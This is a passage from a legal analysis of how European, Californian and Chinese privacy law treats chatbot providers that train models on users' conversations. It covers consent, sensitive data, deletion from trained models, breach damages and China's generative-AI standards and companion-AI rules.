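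However, the symmetry rule applies only when a business is seeking consent or handling a request under the CCPA, such as a request to stop selling data. A company that trains on its own users' chats generally needs consent only if the training is incompatible with what people could reasonably expect when it collected the data. Training on resumed chats is the most likely to need consent, since Anthropic collected the older messages under a policy that ruled out training. Anthropic could reply that the pop-up told users about resumed chats before they went back to them, which would be a good answer for users who read it.

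### The same switch as an opt-out

The pop-up's failings as consent do not make Anthropic's training unlawful in Europe, because the company also claims legitimate interests. ConductAtlas has published the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's privacy policy side by side. The January version listed legitimate interests, and consent for feedback that users submit. The July version added scientific research and no longer specified that consent was for feedback. Scientific research is not one of the six grounds in Article 6, so it would have to accompany one that is.

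Under the GDPR's legitimate interests basis, a provider can train on conversations without users' consent if it passes the three-step test. Letting users opt out without giving a reason counts in its favour. The opt-out setting must be easy to find and must work, but it doesn't have to show that the user agreed. A user who leaves it unchanged has not consented, but the provider can still rely on legitimate interests.

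For Gemini, Google relies on legitimate interests to improve its models with text chats, and on consent to use audio and recordings from Gemini Live, its feature for spoken and video conversations. Accordingly, the setting for text chats starts on, while Google does not use the audio and recordings by default, as Notebookcheck notes.

Even if a provider relies on legitimate interests, it must tell users clearly and separately that they have a right to object, and small print under a large "Accept" button does this poorly.

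Anthropic has also made its position harder to defend by describing the switch in the language of consent. Its announcement said it would use chats "if you allow us to", while its privacy policy lets it use them "unless you opt out". In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB warned companies not to ask for consent and then fall back on another legal basis if the consent proves invalid. If a regulator read the announcement as a request for consent, Anthropic would have to show that the pop-up obtained valid consent.

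### Sensitive data in chats

However strong its legitimate interests, a provider also needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR for data about such matters as health, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. Few of the exceptions fit training on chats:

- **Explicit consent** requires a clear statement from the person, which is more than ordinary consent. A preset switch cannot provide it.
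- Data that someone has **manifestly made public** is exempt, but a private conversation with a chatbot is the opposite of public.
- **Scientific research** can qualify if EU or national law provides for it, with safeguards. A company cannot create this exception by naming research in its privacy policy.

Health data is a broad category. In October 2024 the Court of Justice held that an online order for pharmacy-only medicines contains health data, even if the customer may be buying them for someone else. By the same reasoning, a question to a chatbot about the side effects of a particular antidepressant is probably health data, even if the user doesn't mention depression.

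Companies try to limit the personal data in training conversations through filters and advice to users. In *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic says it separates chats from user IDs before using them, and filters or obscures sensitive data. It also says it encourages people not to use its products to process personal data, which would rule out many ordinary questions. Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce had already made clear that such advice does not shift legal responsibility to the user.

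### Whether the web-scraping exception could cover prompts

The EDPB has shown some tolerance for sensitive data that AI developers collect by accident. On 7 July 2026 it adopted, for public consultation, its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, which cover the automated copying of web pages.

The draft borrows from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. A search engine cannot inspect every page for sensitive data before listing it. The Court of Justice therefore held that Article 9 binds the operator only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a result. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can apply to scraping for AI training under four conditions:

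- the processing has relevant similarities to a search engine's
- the company collects sensitive data only incidentally, despite measures to prevent it
- it is difficult or impossible to know whether sensitive data is present, and so to avoid collecting it
- the company does what is within its power to stop the data from spreading, by filtering sources, deleting what it finds and preventing the model from revealing the rest

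The law firm Sidley takes this to mean that such processing is "not automatically unlawful" (*What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean*). The consultation ran until 30 October 2026, and the EDPB may still change the text.

The draft does not cover data that a company already holds, so a chatbot provider would have to argue by analogy. The analogy is weak because a search engine points to pages that other people have published, whereas a chatbot provider receives private text from its own customers. The EDPB also suggests that scrapers leave out pages behind a login, where most saved chats are. Health questions are not really incidental to a chatbot either, since any provider knows that people will ask them.

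The provider has a somewhat better argument on the third condition, because it cannot know what someone is about to type. But before training on the chat, it can run an automated check and discard anything about illness.

There is still an argument for extending the exception, because no filter catches everything. If one overlooked diagnosis can make an entire training set unlawful, as the Court's 2023 Meta judgment seems to imply, then even a very careful company could not safely train on chats. A court might accept the search-engine reasoning for the few sensitive passages that get past a good filter, but it would be much harder to accept for unfiltered chats. The EDPB regards consent as impractical for scraping because the scraper has no direct relationship with the people concerned, whereas a chatbot provider has one with its users and can ask for their consent.

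### What opting out can undo

Suppose the woman in Lyon turns off training a month after asking about her sister's multiple sclerosis. If she used Claude, Anthropic will leave her new and stored chats out of future training, but her question will remain in any training run that has already started and in models that are already finished. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* limits the opt-out to new conversations. With Gemini, opting out does not remove a chat that a reviewer has already read.

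To keep its promise to remove a person's stored chats from the training pipeline, Anthropic must be able to find them there. The "de-identified" copies are therefore presumably still linked to the person's account. If so, they are pseudonymised rather than anonymous, and the GDPR still applies to them.

A chat is hard to remove from a finished model because training on it slightly changes a vast number of the model's internal values, each of which also reflects countless other texts. A company has three main options. It can retrain the model without the chat, which works but is extremely expensive. It can filter the model's answers, which keeps the information out of them but leaves it in the model. Or it can try machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. In its draft, the EDPB describes unlearning with guaranteed deletion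 as a future possibility and concedes that with current technology personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model.

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful. This includes training a model on a person's conversations, provided the company had valid consent at the time. The company may still have to act if the model can reproduce the person's data.

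A company that never obtained valid consent, perhaps because it relied on a switch that was on by default, does not have this protection. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 lets national authorities order such a company to erase the data it used unlawfully and, if lesser measures are not enough, the model itself. No European authority appears to have ordered such an erasure over a chatbot's training setting.

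## How California law treats prompts

A chatbot company doesn't need a legal basis to collect prompts from Californians, so the European dispute over consent and legitimate interests hardly arises in California. The CCPA regulates what the company tells its users, how far its use of their data can depart from the purposes they would expect, and what it must do when they object. Suppose the sisters from Lyon lived in a small town near Fresno, and one of them asked a large American company's chatbot the same question about the other's multiple sclerosis.

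### Notice and expected purposes

The provider must give a user notice at or before the moment it collects her prompt. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), the notice must list the categories of data, the purposes, whether the provider sells or shares each category, and how long it intends to keep each category. An online notice can be a link that leads directly to the relevant part of the privacy policy. A provider that gives no notice may not collect the data.

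These rules suit web forms, which ask for specific information such as an address, better than chatbots, where people can type anything. Because a chatbot company can't predict what information it will receive, its safest course is to list almost every sensitive category, but users learn very little from such a broad list.

Section 1798.100 of the CCPA also limits companies to purposes that people would expect or that are compatible with the context in which the data was collected, so notice alone does not make a use lawful. Under section 7002 of the regulations, what people would expect depends on their relationship with the business, the kind of data and where it came from, how clearly the business explained its purpose, and how obvious it is that other companies are involved. In the regulations' example, users of a flashlight app would not expect it to collect their location.

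Answering the question about the landlord obviously passes this test. Training is less clear. Under the regulations, there is a strong link between providing a service and repairing errors in it, but a weak one between storing someone's files and developing unrelated facial recognition software. Training the next version of the same chatbot seems closer to the repair example, especially if the provider announced it prominently. Using the chats to build a tool for pricing insurance would be much closer to the facial recognition example. So a provider can probably train its chatbot on chats without consent in California, although no court or regulator appears to have published a decision on this.

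The provider must also keep the use proportionate. This depends on the minimum data it needs, the possible harm to people, and its safeguards, such as the encryption and automatic deletion suggested in the regulations. A provider that filters its chats and deletes them after a few months therefore has a better case than one that keeps everything for five years. The same proportionality test applies even when the consumer has consented to the purpose.

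A new law, AB 2561, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Venable's *State Quick Hits* describes it as prohibiting an app from undoing a privacy setting that the user has actively chosen, unless the user consents. For example, an update could not turn training back on without consent for someone who had turned it off. The law doesn't seem to affect default settings that the user never actively chose.

### Selling prompts and limiting sensitive data

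Californians can tell a business to stop selling or sharing their data, and the business must comply as soon as feasibly possible, within 15 business days at most. Exchanging data for any valuable consideration counts as a sale, even if no money is involved. From January 2027, a law that CalPrivacy (2025) supported will require browsers to offer a signal that makes the opt-out request automatically.

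If a user clicks "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information", the provider may still train its own model on her chats, because doing so does not count as selling or sharing them. The opt-out also does not cover prompts that the provider sends to a hosting company under a proper service-provider contract.

The CCPA requires consent in a few situations. The main ones for a chat service are:

- selling or sharing the data of someone the company knows to be under 16, where a child of 13 to 15 can agree personally and a parent must agree for a younger one
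- using data for a purpose that fails the test of expectation and compatibility
- selling or sharing data that the company collected while it had no opt-out notice posted
- resuming sale or sharing after a person has opted out, which the company generally may not even propose for 12 months

The law treats a company that wilfully disregards a user's age as knowing it. Sixteen- and seventeen-year-olds have only the adult opt-out, because Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have extended the consent rule to them (Bloomberg Law, *Newsom Vetoes Opt-in Privacy Right For All Minors’ Data*, 2024). The consent rule for children covers only the sale and sharing of data, so it doesn't prevent a provider from training on a 14-year-old's chats.

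Consumers also have the right to limit the use and disclosure of their sensitive data. Under the regulations, sensitive data includes health, sexual orientation, religious beliefs, immigration status, and any data about a person whom the business knows to be under 16. It also includes the contents of a consumer's emails and text messages, unless the business is the intended recipient. The provider is the intended recipient of a prompt, so a prompt isn't sensitive merely because it is private. But if a user pastes in an email from her sister, the pasted text is arguably sensitive, because the sister didn't intend the provider to receive it.

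The exceptions to the right to limit cover most of what a chatbot does. The right doesn't apply when the business does not aim to infer characteristics about the person. The regulations give the example of a website whose visitors search for articles about their health condition, which is very close to asking a chatbot about multiple sclerosis. Another exception allows a business to use sensitive data to improve its own service. The regulations' example is a car rental company that tests its text-recognition software on customers' driver's licences. Training a chatbot to give better answers would seem to fit this exception, if the provider uses no more data than it needs.

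The right matters more if the provider builds profiles. If it inferred from the conversation that the user had a relative with multiple sclerosis and showed the user advertisements for treatments a week later, it would probably have to stop on request.

### The veto of AB 1542

In August 2026 the legislature passed AB 1542, which would have replaced the opt-out for selling sensitive data with a ban. The law firm Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* (2026) describes an exception when the consumer intentionally directs the disclosure or interacts with the third party. Consumer Reports, which co-sponsored the bill, argued that companies routinely sell such data without people's knowledge, which can lead to stalking, identity theft and price discrimination.

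In *AB 1542* (2026), a letter asking Newsom for a veto, the Network Advertising Initiative objected that the ban would apply even where consumers had consented. This was accurate for consent given through an ordinary "I agree" button, which would no longer have been enough, but less so for people who deliberately ask a company to send their data somewhere, since the exception covered them. Newsom vetoed the bill on 27 September 2026.

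AB 1542 would have stopped chatbot providers from passing conversations about illness to advertisers, though not from training on them. Because the bill was vetoed, a company may still sell a diagnosis from a chat until the person objects, provided that the sale passes the purpose test. The test is a real obstacle, since the Attorney General used it against Healthline's health-based advertising. But a regulator has to apply it case by case, whereas the bill would have settled the question in advance.

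### Deleting a chat, and deleting it from a model

When a user asks for deletion, the provider must confirm receipt within 10 business days and answer within 45 calendar days, which it can extend to 90. It can erase the data, deidentify it or combine it into aggregate figures. It must pass the request on to its service providers and, where feasible, to anyone who bought the data. It can delay acting on data in backups until it restores or next uses them.

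The CCPA's right to deletion has exceptions, including one for internal uses that match what the person expected when she provided the data. A provider might cite this exception to keep a chat in its training set, but it would have to explain to her in detail why it refused to delete the chat.

A trained model is a harder case, which the legislature tried to address in AB 1008, signed by Governor Newsom on 28 September 2024. Under the law, personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including encrypted files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". A provider therefore cannot take its chat logs outside the CCPA by encrypting them.

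The privacy agency's staff thought AB 1008 changed little. Mahoney (2024), in *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, called it a "helpful reiteration of existing law" and advised the agency's board to support it. On that view, people could already ask to see, correct or delete their data in an AI system. Her memo cited Indiana University researchers who gave ChatGPT's programming interface the names and email addresses of New York Times reporters and found that later queries could return such details.

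It is much less clear what a company has to do when someone asks it to delete her data from a model. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, point out that an earlier draft referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks", meaning the internal numbers that training adjusts. The final text refers to AI "systems" and doesn't define them. A system could include the software around the model, such as a filter that blocks certain answers. An analysis prepared for the Assembly suggested four ways to comply:

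- filter what goes into and comes out of the system
- leave the person's data out of the training data
- fine-tune the model so that it no longer produces the information
- change the model's internal numbers directly

If the system is what counts, a good output filter may be enough, because the system can then no longer output the information, but if the model itself contains personal data, the filter only hides it. Francis and colleagues note that filtering is also awkward because the company has to keep the person's details to recognise and block them.

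The filter reading fits the text better. The definition depends on what a system can output, the legislature dropped the reference to weights, and its own analysts listed filtering first. But the filter has to work. For the sister near Fresno, a provider could easily block her name, but it would be hard to block every description that identifies her, such as "the woman who runs the only bakery in town". The provider would also lose this defence if it released the model's weights, because anyone could run the model without the filter. If the weights do contain personal data, licensing the model to another company could count as selling that data, and the opt-out rights that apply to sales would follow.

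AB 1008 also doesn't specify how hard someone must try before a system counts as "capable" of producing the data. A model might repeat a passage only once in a million attempts, or only after an expert attack. Neither the agency nor the Attorney General appears to have published a decision on this, or on whether a company must ever retrain a model to satisfy a deletion request.

### Suing over stolen chat logs

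Section 1798.150 of the CCPA gives businesses an indirect reason to encrypt. The section, as reproduced by FindLaw, lets people sue a business if its poor security allows someone to steal certain "nonencrypted and nonredacted" data about them. They can claim statutory damages without proving that they lost money.

The section borrows its list of data from an older security law, which LegalFix's *Section 1798.81.5* (2019) sets out. It covers a person's first name or initial and last name, combined with at least one of the following:

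- a Social Security number
- a driver's licence, passport, tax or similar government number
- a bank account or card number, with any code needed to use it
- medical information
- health insurance information
- biometric data used to authenticate someone, such as a fingerprint
- genetic data, which the legislature added later

It also covers an email address together with a password or security answer that opens the account.

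Most prompts contain nothing on this list. The bakery prompt doesn't, because it leaves out the sister's name, even though everyone in town could identify her. If it included her full name, her diagnosis would probably qualify. "Medical information" means medical history, or treatment or diagnosis by a health care professional, so a user's own suspicion that he is depressed might not count. An affair, immigration status and a draft resignation letter are not on the list, however much harm their exposure would do. The prompts most likely to qualify are pasted documents, such as tax forms and hospital letters, or code that contains login details.

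It is unclear whether a name counts if it appears only in the account records. If thieves took those records along with the chats, a claimant could argue that the thieves had her name "in combination with" her medical history, since the law doesn't require both to be in one document. The argument would be much weaker if the chats contained only random account numbers and the table linking those numbers to names was stored elsewhere and not stolen.

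Encryption protects the company under section 1798.150 only if it stops the thief from reading the data. The section does not cover the theft of an encrypted disk without its key. Disk encryption should be no defence, however, if an intruder gets in through the provider's own systems and copies readable text.

Suppose a provider leaves a database open to the internet and thieves copy 100,000 readable chat logs. Two thousand of the logs each contain the full name and Social Security number of a different California resident. At the current rates of $107 to $799 per person per incident, the provider faces between $214,000 and $1,598,000 in statutory damages. The table compares this with two variations.

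| People whose data qualifies | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 with a name and Social Security number | $214,000 | $1,598,000 |
| The same 2,000, plus 5,000 others with a name and a doctor's diagnosis | $749,000 | $5,593,000 |
| All 100,000, if the section covered every kind of prompt | $10,700,000 | $79,900,000 |

Because this section covers only a narrow list of data, the people in the other 98,000 logs in the basic example could claim nothing, which reduces the provider's exposure by 98%. The claimants may not be users of the chatbot, since an accountant might have pasted in a client's tax return. One log could also hold a spreadsheet of 500 employees, so there could be far more claimants than logs.

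When choosing a figure within the range, a court considers factors such as how serious and deliberate the failure was, how long it lasted, and the company's wealth. People must give the business 30 days' notice before seeking statutory damages, and a business that cures the violation in that time can avoid the claim. It's hard to see how a business could cure the theft of a conversation, since improving security afterward does not count as a cure.

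Since January 2026, companies have also had to notify affected Californians within 30 days of discovering a breach, with limited exceptions, according to BakerHostetler. This duty covers largely the same list of data, so the provider in the example might not have to notify the other 98,000 people. Regulators could still seek fines over the whole set of logs, because the duty of reasonable security covers all personal data.

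### Risk assessments and security audits

Regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 require many companies to carry out and document a risk assessment before they start certain activities, including selling or sharing personal data and processing sensitive data. A general chatbot will almost certainly process health data, so its provider should expect to need one. Companies have until 31 December 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026 and continues.

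Mahoney's memo described a draft of the rules that would have required risk assessments for large language models trained on personal data. The final text covers training only for certain technologies, mainly facial or emotion recognition and systems that make significant decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It also covers models that the company "permits others to use" for such decisions, so a provider could fall under the training rule if its terms let customers screen job applicants with its model without a human making the decision.

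The assessment must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits, and the company may not describe its purpose in generic terms such as "to improve our services", which the regulations specifically reject. This should make the assessment harder for chatbot companies such as OpenAI, which calls its training setting "Improve the model for everyone". These companies would have to explain what they want to improve and the minimum personal data they need to do it. They must also record their safeguards. The regulations suggest, but don't require, encryption and several newer techniques, including trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor) and homomorphic encryption (which allows computation on data that stays encrypted).

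By 1 April 2028, companies must send the agency a summary of their assessments for 2026 and 2027, with an executive's declaration under penalty of perjury. They must provide the full report only if the agency or the Attorney General demands it, and then within 30 days.

A business also needs an annual cybersecurity audit if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data. The same applies if its revenue is above the CCPA's general threshold and it processes either the data of 250,000 consumers or households or the sensitive data of 50,000 consumers in a year. The big chatbot companies surely qualify. For businesses with more than $100 million in revenue in 2026, the first audit covers the year from 1 January 2027, and the report is due by 1 April 2028.

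The auditor must examine encryption "at rest and in transit", if applicable, and other matters such as who has access to personal data and how the company disposes of it. The auditor can be an employee if independent of the security team, and cannot rely primarily on managers' assertions. If the auditor finds that missing encryption increases the risk of a breach, the report must describe the gap and the company must document a plan and timetable for closing it. A company that ignored its audit and then lost its chat logs in a breach would have trouble defending its security as reasonable, although the audit requirement isn't quite a duty to encrypt.

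The list doesn't mention encryption in use, so a provider can pass this part of the audit even though its servers hold every prompt in readable form while the model processes it.

### Enforcement and lawsuits

By early December 2026, neither California regulator appears to have announced a CCPA fine or settlement over chatbot prompts. Their recent cases mostly concern advertising and opt-outs. Lyft agreed to pay $1.8 million in October because its app offered no way to opt out of the sale of data, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million for sharing website visitors' data with advertisers without notice or an opt-out (Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*). Regulators could easily bring a similar case against a chatbot company that made the same mistakes, but these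 cases are little evidence of how they view training on prompts.

The state also sued OpenAI in November. According to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the state alleges that the company developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. These allegations do not concern how OpenAI treats prompts.

Private plaintiffs have broader grounds to sue under California's wiretapping law, the California Invasion of Privacy Act, than under the CCPA. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed a claim under the act to proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant took telephone orders for Domino's Pizza. The customer argued that ConverseNow had listened in on her call without her consent, and the judge considered it important that the company could use the calls to improve its own products. The legislature restricted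 some website-tracking lawsuits under the act in 2026, but Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026) notes that wiretapping and eavesdropping claims, which plaintiffs often bring over chat tools, remain available.

The dispute most directly about chat logs involves Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. The company planned to auction its platform on 1 December 2026, along with the private chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the plan, saying it had no safeguards for the people whose conversations were for sale (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)).

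The CCPA's definition of a sale excludes data that a company transfers as an asset when a buyer takes control of all or part of the business. If a buyer takes over Character.AI's platform along with the chats, that exclusion probably applies, so neither an adult's opt-out nor the consent rule for under-16s would block the transfer. The buyer would have to comply with the CCPA after the transfer and notify users before using their chats in ways materially inconsistent with what Character.AI had promised them.

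## China's consent and security rules for AI chat services

Chinese chatbot companies can't rely on legitimate interests, so they need consent for most uses of a prompt beyond answering it. Since 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other agencies have added rules for AI services. As written, these rules are stricter about training on chats than the law in Europe or California. Regulators have published much less about enforcing them.

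### When the PIPL requires consent

As in Europe, a provider can rely on the contract ground to answer a user's question, but hardly to train a later model. None of the other grounds in Article 13 of the PIPL fits a private conversation well, which leaves consent as the basis for training.

Article 14 requires a provider to ask for consent again if it changes the purpose or method of processing or the categories of data. A company that collected chats to answer them and later decides to train on them therefore needs fresh consent, even from users who accepted its privacy policy when they signed up. It must give people a convenient way to withdraw consent (Article 15). It also can't refuse to serve people who say no unless it needs the data to provide the service (Article 16), so it can't require users to accept training as a condition of using the service.

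Sensitive data requires separate consent. Article 28 defines it as data whose leak or misuse could easily injure a person's dignity or endanger their safety or property. Its examples include health, religious belief, biometrics, financial accounts, location tracking and all data about children under 14. A bank account number is therefore sensitive in China but not under Article 9 of the GDPR. Political opinions and sexual orientation are on the European list but not among the Chinese examples, although they would often meet the Article 28 definition.

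This is awkward for a chatbot provider, which doesn't know that a prompt is sensitive until the user has sent it. The provider could ask every user a separate question about sensitive data in advance. Or it could scan stored chats and discard anything sensitive before training, which is probably easier.

Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 29 of the PIPL requires separate consent when the provider relies on another legal ground, such as contract. The State Council's regulations on network data security, in force since January 2025, list separate consent among the duties of controllers that rely on consent. If the duty applies only to those controllers, a provider can answer a user's question about her own illness without separate consent, but needs it to train on the question. The regulations don't settle how the rules apply when the question is about her sister's illness.

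Passing data to another controller also needs separate consent. Under Article 23, the provider must first tell people who the recipient is, how to contact it, what data it will get, and what it will do with the data. Sending prompts to a hosting company that acts as a processor doesn't trigger this rule. A merger doesn't trigger it either, and Article 22 only requires the company to tell people who the new controller is. A Chinese equivalent of the Character.AI sale might therefore also need no consent, unless the buyer wanted to use the chats for something new.

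### Encryption and de-identification under Article 51

Article 51 of the PIPL requires controllers to use technical measures such as encryption and de-identification, limit employees' access, train staff and plan for incidents. Because the measures must match the risk, a regulator could reasonably fault a provider for storing conversations about illness on unencrypted disks. It would find it harder to object to readable prompts in a server's memory, since ordinary chatbots can't work without them.

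De-identification reduces the harm from a leak but doesn't remove the need for consent, since the PIPL exempts only anonymised data. Anonymised data can't be used to identify a person and can't be restored to its original form.

Good encryption may also spare a controller from having to notify people after a leak. Article 57 requires the controller to act immediately and notify the authorities and the people affected. It doesn't have to notify those people if its measures effectively prevent harm, which would probably cover a stolen disk that the thief can't decrypt. The authorities can still order it to do so.

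Before processing sensitive data, a controller must also assess the effects on people and keep the report for at least three years (Articles 55 and 56). Small controllers have had lighter rules since September 2026, which may help a start-up with a niche chatbot but probably not a company with millions of users.

### The 2023 measures on generative AI

In July 2023, seven Chinese agencies issued measures for generative AI that took effect on 15 August. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces China Law Translate's English translation in its entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company's in-house tools, but the PIPL still applies to such tools.

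Article 7 requires providers to have consent for any personal data in their training data, or to meet another condition in a law or administrative regulation. This rules out the argument that the consent rules don't apply to training because it is a technical matter. It doesn't add to the PIPL's list of legal grounds for processing personal data.

Article 11 deals with prompts directly. Providers must protect what users enter and the records of their use. They must not:

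- collect unnecessary personal data
- unlawfully keep inputs and usage records that can identify the user
- unlawfully give inputs and usage records to others

They must also promptly handle people's requests to see, copy, correct or delete their data.

The duty to protect inputs isn't limited to personal data. A company's unreleased accounts, which the GDPR doesn't cover unless they mention an individual, get some protection in China when an employee pastes them into a public chatbot. But the word "unlawfully" weakens the limit on storage. Article 11 sets no maximum period, so providers must look to the PIPL, which allows storage only for the shortest period necessary for the purpose, and to other laws that require them to keep records. A draft from April 2023 would also have banned providers from profiling users based on their inputs, but the final text omits that ban.

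### What standard GB/T 45654-2025 asks for

The measures don't specify how a provider should prove that it has consent. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is far more detailed, and an appendix describes how an assessor can check each requirement. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

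| Section | Requirement | How an assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.3 | Records of user authorisation for prompts used in training | Samples at least 1,000 prompts, or 10% of them; every one must have a record |
| 4.2.3 | Consent for personal data in training data | Samples at least 1,000 items known to contain personal data, or 10% of them, plus 4,000 items from the whole training set |
| 4.2.3 | Separate consent for sensitive data in training data | The same sample sizes, for sensitive data |
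| 6.3 | A convenient way to turn off training on what users enter, with a prominent notice | Finds the setting, for example within four clicks of the main screen, and tests whether it works |

The body of the standard seems to require both consent and compliance with "other circumstances" in the law in every case, while the appendix accepts either one. The drafters presumably meant the appendix's version, since it matches Article 7 of the 2023 measures.

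Consent must come from the "corresponding individuals", meaning the people the data is about. Read literally, section 4.2.3 requires the provider to get separate consent from the sister with multiple sclerosis or keep her diagnosis out of the training set, and only excluding it is realistic.

The sampling test can miss rare violations, even though a single one in the sample is enough to fail it. If one item in 1,000 contains sensitive data without consent, the chance that a random sample of 4,000 misses all of them is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2%. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance rises to about 67%. At that rate, a provider with 100 million chats in its training set could have 10,000 unlawful ones and still pass about two times out of three, even if the assessor recognised every sensitive item in the sample.

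### Opt-in, opt-out or both

Section 6.3 on its own describes an opt-out. It requires a way to turn training off, which implies that training may be on, but it doesn't specify a default. Anthropic's training setting, which users reach through a menu, Settings and then Privacy, would meet the four-click limit.

The requirement for authorisation records, however, suggests that leaving a switch untouched does not count as authorisation. For personal data, the standard requires consent, which must be explicit under the PIPL. In 2019 the CAC and three other agencies listed pre-selected agreement to a privacy policy as a way of collecting data without consent. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view of Planet49's pre-ticked box.

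The standard is best read as requiring both prior consent and an off switch. The provider asks first, records the answer, and then offers a switch so that people can change their minds, which also satisfies the PIPL's rule on withdrawal. It must ask separately for sensitive data. A provider could argue that a general authorisation and an off switch are enough, but only for prompts without any personal data.

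In a Legal Daily interview about companion robots, *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026), Zhang Li, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, said that a company should notify users of training separately and prominently and get their consent to it. He said that a general clause can't cover this, and he rejected treating acceptance of the user agreement as authorisation to leave training switched on. He also said that buying or activating a robot doesn't amount to permanent, irrevocable consent. This is one academic's view, but it follows closely from Articles 14 and 15 of the PIPL.

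### The force of a recommended standard

The "T" in GB/T stands for *tuijian*, or "recommended". Chinese law requires companies to follow mandatory standards but only encourages them to follow recommended ones. A regulator therefore couldn't fine a provider just because its switch was six clicks away. It would have to show a breach of the PIPL or another binding rule, and could use the standard as evidence of what a careful company does.

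The standard has more force in practice than its label suggests. According to its introduction, it is meant to support the filing, testing and evaluation of services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Under the 2023 measures, these services, which generally include large public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. A company that fails the standard's tests will probably have trouble with its filing. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and other AI companies helped draft the standard, so they can't easily call it impractical.

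The translators at CSET, however, consider it unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the rules when Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. An assessment before launch also can't show what happens to chats a year later unless someone repeats it.

### Article 16 of the rules on human-like AI

The newest rules cover AI companions. The CAC and four other agencies issued interim measures on human-like interaction services on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July and apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction.

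People tell such services things they might not tell a search engine. In a 2026 Legal Daily commentary, *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案*, Cui Jingzi argues that simulated empathy leads users to trust a machine as they would a person, while the company earns money by keeping them attached. Cui thinks the new rules still need more detail to protect users' rights.

Article 16 covers what happens to the conversations. The agencies narrowed its training rule considerably between the draft, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见* (2025), and the final text, translated in full in the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

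| | Draft, December 2025 | Final rules, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for interaction data that is the user's sensitive data |
| Security | Measures such as encryption, access control and security audits | Measures such as encryption and access control |
| Giving chats to third parties | Clear consent or a legal exception; for data from a service's minor mode, also a guardian's separate consent | Clear consent or a legal exception |
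| Control over past chats | Users can delete them; guardians can ask for deletion of a minor's | Users can copy or delete them |
| Fines set by the rules themselves | None | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The draft would have required a company to get separate consent to train on any conversation, whatever its topic. Under the final rules, the company first has to decide which parts are sensitive. This is hard in a companion app. Someone who writes every night that he can't sleep and sees no point in getting up has probably disclosed something about his mental health, though he has named no illness. The draft would have made this judgment unnecessary, but it would also have left the company with much less training data.

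Older rules still apply, which limits the effect of the narrowing. A provider still needs ordinary consent to train on personal data that isn't sensitive. The draft's broad rule in effect still covers children under 14, because the PIPL treats all their data as sensitive. Article 17 of the new rules separately requires a parent's consent to process that data.

Article 16 restricts training on the *user's* sensitive data. If a woman tells a virtual friend that her sister has multiple sclerosis, the restriction doesn't clearly cover the diagnosis, because it is her sister's. The PIPL does cover it, but a company that designed its filter around Article 16 alone might miss it.

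### Excluded services and small fines

The rules exclude customer service bots, question-and-answer services, work assistants, educational tools and scientific research, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. Most uses of a general chatbot therefore fall outside Article 16. For example, if a user mentions a sister's diagnosis in a question about tenancy law, only the PIPL and the 2023 measures protect that information.

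It's less clear whether the rules cover a general chatbot that someone uses as a confidant for months. The definition depends on what the service provides, so one user's habits probably don't bring the whole product under the rules. A chatbot that remembers past conversations and adopts a warm, consistent personality would be harder to exclude. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also says the rules are unlikely to cover providers outside China, because they don't mention such providers and the 2023 measures do.

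The rules' own fines are small. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the case is serious, the authorities can fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The range rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. For a large AI company, these fines would matter far less than an order to stop providing the service, which the authorities can also issue.

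However, these fines apply only where no other law sets a penalty. Training on sensitive chats without separate consent also breaches the PIPL, which has a fixed maximum fine of 50 million yuan, 250 times the largest fine in the new rules. The smaller fines therefore apply mainly to duties that other laws don't impose, such as reminding users every two hours to watch how long they have been chatting.

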